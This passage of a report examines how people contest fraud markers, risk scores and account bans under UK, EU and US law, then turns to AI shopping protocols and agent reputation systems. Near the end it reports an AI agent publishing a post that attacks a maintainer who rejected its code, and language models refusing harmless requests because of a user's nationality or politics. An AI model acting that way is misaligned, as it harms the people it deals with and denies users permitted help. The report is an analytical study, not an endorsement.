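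A person who wants a marker removed must first complain to the organisation that filed it. If that fails, Cifas can review the case independently, and the Financial Ombudsman Service can order the marker's removal. In one case, an ombudsman found that HSBC had not been entitled to file markers against a customer, Miss P. HSBC had to remove them and pay her £200. Another customer, Mr A, said that he had lost a mortgage and a job opportunity because of a marker filed by the lender Zopa. Zopa accepted that it should never have filed the marker and offered him £250, which the Financial Ombudsman Service's investigator considered fair. If Mr A was right about the job, £250 covers very little of his loss. Such small payments give firms little financial reason to check their evidence, although disputes also take up staff time.

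Removing one fraud record may not remove the others. After a Cifas marker against a Santander customer disappeared, the Financial Ombudsman Service noted that a second fraud database, National Hunter, still held an entry about "false instrument(s) paid in". The ombudsman understood that this entry would also last six years and might explain the customer's trouble with other banks. In a case about the lender MPowered, the ombudsman found that the marker against a customer met the standard of proof and declined to order its early removal, though the customer still denied submitting false documents.

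The Financial Ombudsman Service says it hears from thousands of people unhappy about Cifas markers. It upheld 27% of all the complaints it resolved between October and December 2025, but that figure covers every financial product, so the rate for markers could be higher or lower. Even an exact rate would not show what share of markers are wrong, and the same limit applies to the appeal figures that platforms publish.

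### Bank and merchant files in the United States

Two companies hold comparable records on American bank customers. ChexSystems collects reports from banks about problems such as unpaid overdrafts and suspected fraud, and generally keeps them for five years. It also sells a score from 100 to 899. Early Warning Services, which seven large banks own, supplies similar information and can keep records for up to seven years. These records can prevent a person from opening an account even if they owe nothing on any loan.

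Both companies count as consumer reporting agencies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so people can obtain their files and dispute errors. A bank that turns someone down because of such a file must tell them which company supplied it. If a bank treats an unpaid overdraft as a sign of dishonesty, as it would fraud, it will exclude people who were only short of money and who may need a basic account to get their finances in order.

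Online merchants have their own scoring firms. Sift, one of the best known, combines data from many websites and apps and gives its clients a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a user is fraudulent. In 2019 the journalist Kashmir Hill requested her file from Sift for an article in The New York Times and received more than 400 pages. The file included messages she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of Yelp food orders, and a log of when she had opened the app for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

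A file that covers many shops helps expose fraudsters who switch between them, because each shop sees only part of their activity. But a person would struggle to correct it. The subject of a Cifas marker can answer a single accusation, but someone reading 400 pages of ordinary purchases can't tell which of them lowered their score, if any did, and the score could be wrong even if every entry were accurate.

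### How much fraud shared records prevent

Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* argues that the database identifies risk in real time with little inconvenience to applicants, and keeps down costs that businesses might otherwise pass on to customers. Cifas also lets people who fear impersonation register for a flag that protects them by prompting lenders to check applications made in their name more carefully.

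Cifas estimates that its own products and services helped businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025, or about £5,400 per recorded case. Members' other checks might have stopped some of this fraud anyway, and the figure does not subtract the losses of honest people whom members refused.

A rough calculation of how much those omissions matter assumes that the 28% of cases accusing the customer or applicant produced 28% of the savings, or about £670 million, and that a wrong marker costs an innocent person £10,000 over six years. The harm would then exceed the savings only if more than 54% of these 124,000 cases were wrong. If the true savings were a fifth of Cifas' estimate, that threshold would be about 11%. The database could therefore do more good than harm even with a fair number of mistakes, but no one can tell without knowing how many markers are wrong.

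Banks could test how people with fraud markers would use an account by giving a random sample of them a basic account with no credit and low transfer limits. Lenders learned about refused borrowers in a similar way, from loans that Monedo approved at random. If few people in the sample misused their accounts, banks would know that they could safely accept more people with markers. The restrictions would cap losses from the experiment but would also make the results less informative about ordinary accounts.

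### New rules on closures and "debanking"

British regulations made in 2025 require banks and payment firms to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and to provide a sufficiently detailed and specific explanation. The rules apply to contracts agreed from April 28, 2026, so many existing customers don't benefit. There are also exceptions, including one for suspected serious crime, so a person wrongly suspected of fraud may get neither the longer notice nor the explanation. That exception has a sound purpose, since a money launderer could use the 90 days to empty the account. A bank could prevent this by restricting transfers during the notice period, but an honest customer would then barely be able to use the account.

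In the United States, recent debate has centred on "debanking", the closure or refusal of accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. An executive order in August 2025 called for fair access to banking. Final rules published in April and June 2026 prohibit three federal regulators from pushing banks to drop customers because of their views, or solely because they do lawful but politically disfavoured business that might harm the bank's reputation. According to summaries by FinCEN and the banking regulators, the rules restrain regulators and do not give customers a right to an account.

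The OCC (2025) preliminarily found that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had policies that restricted services to some lawful businesses or subjected them to extra review. In more detailed findings, the OCC (2025) reported that most of the banks limited services to private prisons, and that one bank would deal with certain firearms makers and retailers only if they followed what it considered best practices for gun sales. People wrote these policies for whole industries, so the policies are not evidence that fraud software singled out customers for their beliefs.

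The OCC followed up in October 2026 after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents. According to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026), it found that the nine banks had policies or practices that may have influenced decisions to deny or limit services based on customers' political or religious views. This finding doesn't establish how many people lost an account for that reason. To find out, investigators would need to compare the banks' internal reasons for individual closures. Customers can't do this themselves, because banks can send the same letter, with no reason given, whether they close an account over a fraud flag or over politics.

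## What courts and laws have required when people contest a score

A bank customer who gets a closure letter with no reasons may have a right to complain, but they have nothing specific to answer. Contestability has eight parts, and people often have some of them without the others:

- notice that a company has made a decision, early enough to respond
- reasons for the decision
- access to the evidence behind it
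- a reviewer with the power to reverse it
- an independent body to turn to if the company refuses
- a deadline for the answer
- compensation for losses that a mistake causes
- correction wherever the company has sent the score

If one protection is missing, the others can be useless. Michigan gave people 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, but that did not help anyone who learned of the finding after the deadline.

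Most European disputes about scores involve the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles people to learn about the logic of such decisions. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring and service security among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so the GDPR restricts fraud scoring but does not ban it.

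### Uber's two reviewers

Companies often defend a decision by pointing out that a human made it. Uber did this when four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under Uber's protocols, these employees had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that a lower court accepted this as human intervention because both employees had to agree.

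In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome or what they were qualified to judge, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court found that the employees' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' data rights, supported the drivers in court.

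The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview can supply evidence the software lacked, which a second check needs to be useful. But a company could also read out a script and confirm the flag whatever the driver said. Figures on how often reviewers reject the software's flags would be better evidence that their judgement matters.

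The court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the three drivers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, reports that the explanation had to cover the factors considered and their weights at an aggregate level. The court took a similar view of Ola, another ride-hailing company, which used "fraud probability scores" in allocating work and fares. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the information given to drivers had to be complete enough for them to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

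The drivers won their case but did not promptly get an explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of penalties. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, Uber had given two drivers more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the software's role.

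The court also limited the right to an explanation of the logic to fully automated decisions, so a driver can lose that right once a human is genuinely involved. Metikoš criticises this because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020, when it granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

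In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French privacy regulator CNIL, says the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber plans to appeal and that the company says its policies include human review and ways to dispute decisions.

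Requiring human review before every suspension could let a thief who has taken over a driver's account keep working under the driver's name until a reviewer acts. A short automatic pause followed by a prompt review would prevent this, but the pause would need to fit one of Article 22's exceptions. The fine came roughly six years after more than 170 French drivers complained in 2020, and it does not by itself restore an account or replace lost income.

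### When a score counts as a decision

A scoring firm can also argue that its client made the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, records that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets.

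The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

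OQ had not yet won, however. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal and whether an exception made the scoring lawful.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. If a marketplace automatically blocks payouts to people above a certain Adyen score, the score closely resembles SCHUFA's. If staff use the score only to decide which cases to read first, and often clear the people they investigate, it probably does not count as a decision. The same score could therefore count as a decision on one marketplace but not on another, and the firm that produced it might not know how each client used it.

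### The explanation a company owes

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Austrian phone customer's case, Dun & Bradstreet, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The company might instead explain how much different data would have changed the result.

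If Dun & Bradstreet told an honest applicant that €200 more monthly income would have led to acceptance, the applicant could check whether the company had recorded their income correctly. In a fraud case, the same kind of explanation could show someone how to avoid the flag. A seller who learned that a different phone number would have prevented the flag could buy another number. The Court suggested this kind of explanation as one that could be appropriate, so a company may have room to explain a fraud flag in another way.

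An explanation can also show that accurate data led to an unfair result. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised workers who missed shifts, even if they were sick or on strike. Those workers needed to challenge the rule that treated every absence alike, because correcting their attendance records would not have helped them.

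In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. People could still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Companies could defend automatic fraud checks more easily, because the option of employing reviewers would no longer be an argument that automation was unnecessary. The quality of review after the decision would matter more.

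### New European rules for workers and users

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives app workers stronger rights than the GDPR does. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violates the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, offer compensation. These duties also apply when software only supports a decision, so a platform cannot avoid explaining itself by adding a human reviewer. They protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

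Few workers could rely on these rights when the deadline for national laws arrived on December 2, 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Estonia, Italy and Slovakia as compliant, but not Lithuania.

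Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill to implement the directive, but no draft had been published by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Czech Republic had a draft law, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to take effect on January 1, 2027. Until a country passes its law, a driver there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber, though the GDPR still applies. The EU can fine countries that are late, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers, but such a fine does not help a driver who has already lost an account.

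Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a service that stores users' content to give reasons when it suspends an account because the content was illegal or broke its terms. The service must explain the facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires larger online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months and bars them from deciding complaints by software alone. A user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

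The DSA's protection depends on why the account was closed. It applies well to a ban for a threatening post, but a ban over a suspicious card or a failed identity check might not concern the user's content, so the service may owe the user less explanation.

### American rights depend on who compiled the score

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people strong rights over some shared files. If a company refuses someone because of a consumer report, that person has 60 days to request a free copy. If they dispute an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything wrong or unverifiable. The person can also ask the agency to notify certain recent recipients of the correction, while few other rules ensure that corrections reach everyone who received the error.

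But the Act generally does not cover a company's records of its own dealings with a customer. An online service that closes an account because of its own fraud score may therefore have no duties to the customer under it, whereas a bank that refuses an applicant because of a ChexSystems file must send a notice. Whether a fraud score bought from another firm counts as a consumer report depends on what data the score contains and how clients use it, an issue EPIC raised about Airbnb. The Act also does not require a bank to reconsider its refusal after the agency corrects the file.

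The table compares what the main laws provide for each part of contestability when they apply. Whether a law applies is often disputed.

| Part | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | DSA | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That automated decisions are in use | By the day the decision takes effect | With the decision | When a report contributes to a refusal |
| Reasons | Logic and main factors | Written reasons | Facts and the rule broken | Source of the report; key factors for credit scores |
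| Evidence | Person's own data | No general right to the whole case file | Only the facts in the explanation | Person's file |
| Reviewer | Human intervention | Human review | Qualified staff at larger platforms | Agency checks the data, not the refusal |
| Independent body | Regulator or court | National authority or court | Certified body, not binding; court | Court |
| Deadline | Usually one month for a data request | Two weeks | Usually 90 days at the outside body | Usually 30 days for a dispute |
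| Compensation | Yes, for damage | If the platform cannot correct the decision | Yes, for damage | Yes, for violations |
| Correction elsewhere | Company tells recipients where feasible | Through the GDPR | None specific | Agency tells some recipients on request |

Some American cities regulate the decision to deactivate a worker, regardless of who compiled the score. Seattle's deactivation law took effect in January 2025 and covers delivery and other app workers. It generally requires 14 days' notice, access to the records behind the decision, and human review, but a company can deactivate a worker immediately for egregious misconduct. Ride-hail drivers contest deactivations through Washington State's process instead.

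New York City's new law requires companies to have a valid reason for deactivating a driver. *Uber's New Deactivation Policies* (Avedian, 2026), a newsletter for drivers, describes typically 14 days' notice for less serious problems, an independent appeal, and in some cases reinstatement with back pay. For someone facing a false complaint, the appeal matters most because the company no longer makes the final decision. Back pay also gives the company a reason to check its evidence.

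California has a much weaker rule. Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that classified app drivers as independent contractors, requires companies to provide an appeals process for drivers they remove, but it doesn't set a deadline or require an independent reviewer. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app workers, sued Uber on April 20, 2026. According to Wallace, the suit alleges that drivers lose access without learning why or being able to challenge it.

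The group wants the court to rule that drivers can claim remedies under California's Labor Code because Uber failed to provide the appeals process Proposition 22 requires. That ruling would threaten Uber's whole employment model, a much stronger sanction than having to reopen a few cases. Uber called the suit a "stunt", and Avedian reports that the company says it provides a clear appeals framework. The earlier survey, in which only 10% of deactivated Uber drivers had appealed successfully, can't settle the dispute, because an appeals process can exist and still reject most people, and Proposition 22 barely specifies how good the process has to be.

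### Do reasons teach abusers how to evade detection?

An Amsterdam court found that Uber had not shown that withholding all information about its fraud checks was necessary or proportionate. Uber had argued that explaining the checks would help people get around them. That risk is real, because even a truthful explanation can reveal which signal to change. But Uber could have given partial information and withheld the most sensitive details.

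How much secrecy is worthwhile depends on how often flags are wrong. In the earlier example, a platform flagged 9,000 abusers and 9,900 honest users, and each honest user wrongly flagged or abuser missed cost the platform and its customers $100 in total. If clear reasons let half of the honest users recover their accounts before suffering any loss, that would save $495,000. To cancel out that saving, the reasons would also have to help 4,950 of the flagged abusers, or 55%, to escape.

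Secrecy is easier to justify when a system is more accurate. With the second check, the platform banned 8,100 abusers and 495 honest users. Helping half of those honest users would save about $25,000, but the platform and its customers would lose that much if 3% of the banned abusers escaped. If each missed abuser also did $900 of damage to outsiders, the break-even escape rates would fall from 55% to 5.5% without the second check and from 3% to 0.3% with it. Abusers can share what they learn, so one detailed explanation could help people the platform has not yet caught. A company should be more careful about explaining how it detects malware writers than how it detects duplicate free trials, and it needs to know its error rate before it can justify saying nothing.

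Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that considers information protected must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. Countries cannot set a blanket rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. The same procedure applies to other people's protected data, so it could help when Uber withholds details to protect a passenger. The regulator or court could compare the complaint with the route and the driver's dashcam footage without giving the driver the passenger's name.

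The drawback is that the accused person may be unable to answer evidence they have not seen. For example, a driver would know that they took a strange route because a road was closed, but the reviewer might not. So the company should disclose the general accusation and the facts the person could explain, even if it gives the detection rule only to the reviewer.

A company can give much of the explanation a person needs by naming the category of problem. An honest driver who reads "We could not verify your insurance" knows what to send, and the message doesn't reveal how the software judges a document. A useful category is narrow enough to point to the evidence that could clear someone, such as an insurance record, a receipt or proof that two accounts belong to different people, and "fraud" is too broad for that. Disclosing a fact about the person's past conduct is usually safer for the company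 than disclosing the threshold at which that fact triggers a flag.

A company can also delay disclosure while it investigates a group of accounts or warns a victim. This makes sense when an early explanation would prompt criminals to move money or delete evidence. But an innocent driver who earns $150 a day would lose $4,500 during a 30-day delay, so a company that delays disclosure should have to review the case quickly, set an end date and compensate the person if it made a mistake.

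### Results before independent bodies

There are few figures on how often people win when someone outside the company decides the case. Three of the four Uber drivers won in Amsterdam, but the court ruled on Uber's procedure, so its decision doesn't prove that they hadn't committed fraud. Michigan judges upheld only 8% of the unemployment fraud findings they heard, while Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service decided 27% of complaints about all financial products in the complainant's favor in a recent quarter.

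The two rates come from very different cases. People who reach an independent body have persisted longer than most, perhaps because they have stronger evidence or more to lose. An independent body could make its figures more useful by reporting the reason for each ban, whether software made the decision, and whether the company lost on the facts or because it failed to send a file.

### Applying the eight parts to a ban from an AI service

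Suppose an AI company bans a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after she asks its model to examine malicious code for a client. A useful notice would reach her outside the closed account and state whether the ban is temporary. It would also identify the kind of activity and roughly when it happened, so that she could tell whether the problem was the client's code or someone else using her password. It would not need to reveal the classifier's threshold or the words that triggered it.

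She also needs her conversations, because they may contain the client's permission to test the system. In the EU, the GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data even if the company has closed the account. Her right to an explanation of the classifier's logic is less certain, because a court would have to find that software alone made the decision and that losing the service affected her significantly. A significant effect is easier to show if she needs the model to serve paying clients than if she uses it to plan holidays. The DSA could require a statement of reasons if the ban concerned content she had stored with the service. But its complaint procedure applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private chatbot might not do that.

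The reviewer should be able to read the exchange in context, contact the client and reopen the account. Company statements that humans "oversee" appeals, such as those reported about Meta, do not show that anyone does this. If the company confirms the ban, an independent specialist who is bound to confidentiality could examine the conversations and the detection rule. A US user would generally have no legal right to such a review, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act would be unlikely to help if the company had relied only on its own records.

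The Platform Work Directive's two-week deadline would be reasonable for a professional user, with a faster answer if the ban had stopped a client's system from working. Compensation could start with a refund of the unused subscription. If the researcher earned $300 a day through the service and lost ten days' work because of a mistake, a $20 refund would cover less than 1% of her $3,000 loss. A company might reasonably limit its liability for consumer accounts, but it could offer business customers a higher limit and a faster review.

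Besides reopening the account, the company should remove the violation from her record, so that it does not count towards a later ban, and take the case out of any training data that labels it as abuse. If the company has warned another company about her, that warning will remain after the account is reopened. Under the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can tell them only if it kept a record of who received the warning.

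## How AI agents may pass on and create scores about people

AI agents could make such records harder to keep. A single purchase can involve an agent, the company that runs it, a payment processor and a seller, and each can pass information about the buyer to the next. Several firms have published message formats that allow a shopping agent's payment request to include a risk score. These documents show what software is allowed to send, but there is much less evidence of what agents actually send, or of people losing a purchase or a job because of it.

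### What a payment request can reveal about a buyer

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT. The buyer saves a card, and OpenAI sends the card details to the seller's payment processor. The processor returns a token, a code that stands in for the card and works only for that purchase. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the request for a token must include at least one risk signal, which consists of a type, a score and a recommended action. One sample request contains the following:

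| Part of the request | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Card | A credit card |
| Permission to pay | One charge of up to $100, by one named merchant, for one checkout, before a set date |
| Risk signal: type | card_testing |
| Risk signal: score | 10 |
| Risk signal: action | authorized |

Card testing is fraud in which criminals try stolen card numbers to learn which still work. The signal therefore concerns how someone is using a card and is not a general judgment of the buyer. The other two actions are "blocked" and "manual_review".

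Card testing was the only type listed in the protocol's documentation on May 30, 2026. The documentation used the January 30 version as its example, and the payment company Checkout.com still used that version by default in late November. Another payments company, Eco, lists a newer stable version dated April 17, which may have added types. Adding a single new type, such as "frequent_refunds", would let the format carry a judgement about the buyer.

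The score is a whole number that indicates severity, but the documentation gives no scale for it. In the protocol's own samples, scores of 5 and 10 go with "authorized" and 15 goes with "manual_review". Worldpay pairs a score of 10 with "manual_review", while Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* pairs it with "blocked". These examples show that the number means little without the action next to it. They were invented for programmers, so they don't prove that the companies would treat a real buyer differently.

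Even the action is ambiguous, because the protocol's documentation calls it a recommendation while OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* calls it the "action taken". A processor that reads "manual_review" as a recommendation might start a review, while a processor that reads it as a report might assume that OpenAI had already done the review. The difference could also matter legally in the European Union. If processors nearly always followed the recommendation, the signal itself might count as an automated decision, as SCHUFA's credit score could.

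Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* describes how the company also handles these requests, so at least four large payment firms have built for the protocol. Actual shopping has lagged. The protocol was designed for Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that Eco reports OpenAI retired in March 2026, after only about a dozen merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify had used it. OpenAI's documentation still described the feature in July.

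### What sellers receive

Stripe's version of the token can carry more information to the seller than OpenAI has to give the processor. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* lists five scores that may come with a token. They estimate the likelihood that the payment will end in a fraudulent dispute, that someone is testing the card, that the card is stolen, that its issuer will decline the payment, and that a bot is using the card. Each score comes with a recommendation to block or continue. The bot score is an odd fit for a system in which software does the shopping, because it has to distinguish a customer's own agent from a criminal's.

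Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* still included a field for the scores in early December 2026, but the field can be empty. Stripe withholds some information from the seller, including the buyer's previous addresses and full card number. The seller makes the final decision, so a customer might see only a declined order and be unable to tell whether OpenAI, Stripe or the seller caused it.

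Stripe also offers broader scores, on request, through Stripe Signals. A business can get them even if it uses another company to process its payments, and can feed them into its own AI agents. One score estimates whether a person is running several accounts to abuse a service. Another estimates whether a subscriber will deliberately leave the next invoice unpaid, and Stripe suggests limiting such a customer's access before losses build up. Clients report what happened afterwards, and Stripe uses the reports to make its scores more accurate. But a client that cuts a customer off early never learns what that customer would have done, so the reports leave out those outcomes, a problem known as selective labels.

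Of these systems, Signals comes closest to a trust score that follows a person from one service to another. Ordinary software can use it just as well as agents can, but agents could widen its use by consulting it for decisions that nobody would have paid to check before, such as whether to accept a $5 order.

Google leaves the scoring to the merchant. When someone buys through its AI shopping services, Google sends the merchant raw data such as the buyer's email address, IP address, device type, time zone and rough location, and the results of checks on the card. This gives the merchant more personal data than a verdict would, but no verdict from Google to follow blindly. If many merchants then send that data to the same scoring firm, the buyer ends up with a shared score anyway.

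### Proof of consent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let a shop verify that a person really told an agent to buy something. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating language models with hidden instructions, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

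In AP2's sample purchase, a user asks an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition shoes from one shop and signs an approval with a $200 limit. This approval, called an open mandate, expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and the shop signs the order. The agent then signs two closed mandates that refer to the order. One goes to the shop and proves that the agent may buy those shoes. The other goes to the card provider and the payment processor and proves that the agent may spend $199. Each recipient checks the mandate it receives against the limits the user approved.

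The protocol also limits what each recipient learns. The user's signed approval can contain a scrambled code in place of each sensitive detail. To reveal one detail, the agent sends it with the random value used to scramble it, and the recipient repeats the scrambling and checks that the result matches the signed code. The other details stay hidden. For example, a user who has approved three shops can prove to one of them that it is on the list without naming the other two.

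A signed mandate makes it harder for a customer to falsely deny placing an order, so shops have less need to score buyers on how likely they are to do so. But the signature doesn't prove that the customer is honest. A thief who has taken over someone's phone may be able to approve a purchase, and a genuine buyer can lie about whether the parcel arrived.

The AP2 payment protocol allows risk scoring. In version 0.2, the payment mandate may include a field called "risk_data", which holds signals collected on the screen where the user gives approval. The protocol doesn't require the field or define its contents, and the sample purchase leaves it out. AP2 also places onward sharing of the mandates outside its scope, so companies can still agree to pass the data on.

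| System | Does it include a score? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes, at least one signal | Seller's payment processor |
| Stripe's payment tokens | Optional | Seller |
| AP2 | Optional, with no set format | Card provider, payment network and processor |
| Google's shopping services | No, only raw data | Seller |

### Agents that hire and judge people

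Agents can also make judgements about people. On RentAHuman, agents choose which people to hire for errands. Human Pages, a similar service, includes workers' "reputation stats" in the search results it gives agents. An agent could use those figures to reject someone before any human sees the application. If it learned only from the people it had hired, it could develop groundless preferences, as language models did in the experiment with invented groups.

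There is little evidence of real hiring by agents. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services on RentAHuman in February 2026 and earned nothing in two days. The tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI start-ups, and people seemed to be behind them. His experience can't show how many jobs the site has arranged since then, but it is a reason not to treat the number of sign-ups as the number of people agents employ. For now, the reputation figures on these sites probably matter much less to most workers than their ratings on Uber.

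People already share trust decisions in open-source software, whose code volunteers often write and maintain in public. AI tools have made it easy to send projects large amounts of poor code. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch to deal with this. A project using Vouch keeps a public text file of contributors its members have vouched for and those they have denounced. The project can require newcomers to find someone to vouch for them, and can block anyone its members have denounced.

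Projects can also set Vouch to read one another's lists. Volunteers would then not have to discover the same troublemaker again, and a newcomer who has done good work on one project could join another more easily. But a denunciation made during a personal quarrel could also spread between projects. Cifas requires clear evidence before a member files a fraud marker, while each project that uses Vouch sets its own standard. Because the list is public, denounced people can at least see who denounced them, which many banned users cannot. Ghostty uses Vouch for its own contributors, but a denunciation would shut someone out of open-source work more widely only if many projects read one another's lists.

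A case from the same month shows that an agent can damage a reputation without producing a score. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent, which ran on the OpenClaw software, looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later apologised, and its anonymous operator said nobody had told it to write the post.

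Shambaugh worried that a future employer's AI system might find the post and count it against him. Nothing in the case shows that any company has refused him anything, but the harm he feared is plausible because an agent that searches the web for information on an applicant has to decide which pages to trust. Airbnb's patented method, which includes web searches, would have the same problem. Unlike a payment signal, which comes from an identifiable company, an agent's accusation can appear under any name.

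### How easily ratings can be faked

The best evidence on how agents' ratings work in practice comes from a system for rating other agents. The system, ERC-8004, is a set of public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner and operators can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until May 13, with more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

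Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Between 3% and 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. The researchers also looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one person poses as many:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed reputation they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
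| Rated agents with no valid ratings once the Sybils' were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A detection method flagged these reviewers as suspicious, so some of them may be false positives. But even if the method overcounts, the design makes manipulation easy. At the median cost on Base, someone could attack a thousand reputations for $2.70. Reviewers can also score different things on different scales, so an average may combine an agent's uptime with its success rate, and a single extreme rating can move the total. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the service but don't have to, and Xiong and colleagues found that few ratings were based on an interaction anyone could verify.

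The study's warning applies mainly to new marketplaces that let anonymous agents rate workers without proof of a completed job. The study doesn't show that most ratings of people are fake. A driver usually has one licence and one face, so can't easily create thousands of identities as an agent's owner can. Uber also knows which passengers took a trip, so a stranger can't review a driver for a fraction of a cent.

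Such a system would also harm people more than agents. The owner of an agent with a ruined reputation can register a new agent, or buy one with a good record, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable. A worker whose reputation is tied to a government ID can do neither. Reviewers on ERC-8004 can revoke a rating, but the registry marks it as revoked instead of deleting it, so a false accusation against a person would remain visible permanently.

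### A forecast in which people keep a reputation too

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose a framework for networks in which people and AI agents hand tasks to one another. They write that human users will need tools to check an agent's reputation while maintaining "their own reputational standing", to limit fraud and malicious use of agents. The paper is a proposal and reports no observations of agents scoring people.

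The reason for scoring users is sensible, since an honest agent's record might suffer if it follows a criminal's order to do harm. The framework would therefore have audits distinguish an agent's failure from a user's malicious order. But those audits would have to judge intentions, and language models making such judgments have refused harmless requests because of a user's stated nationality or politics.

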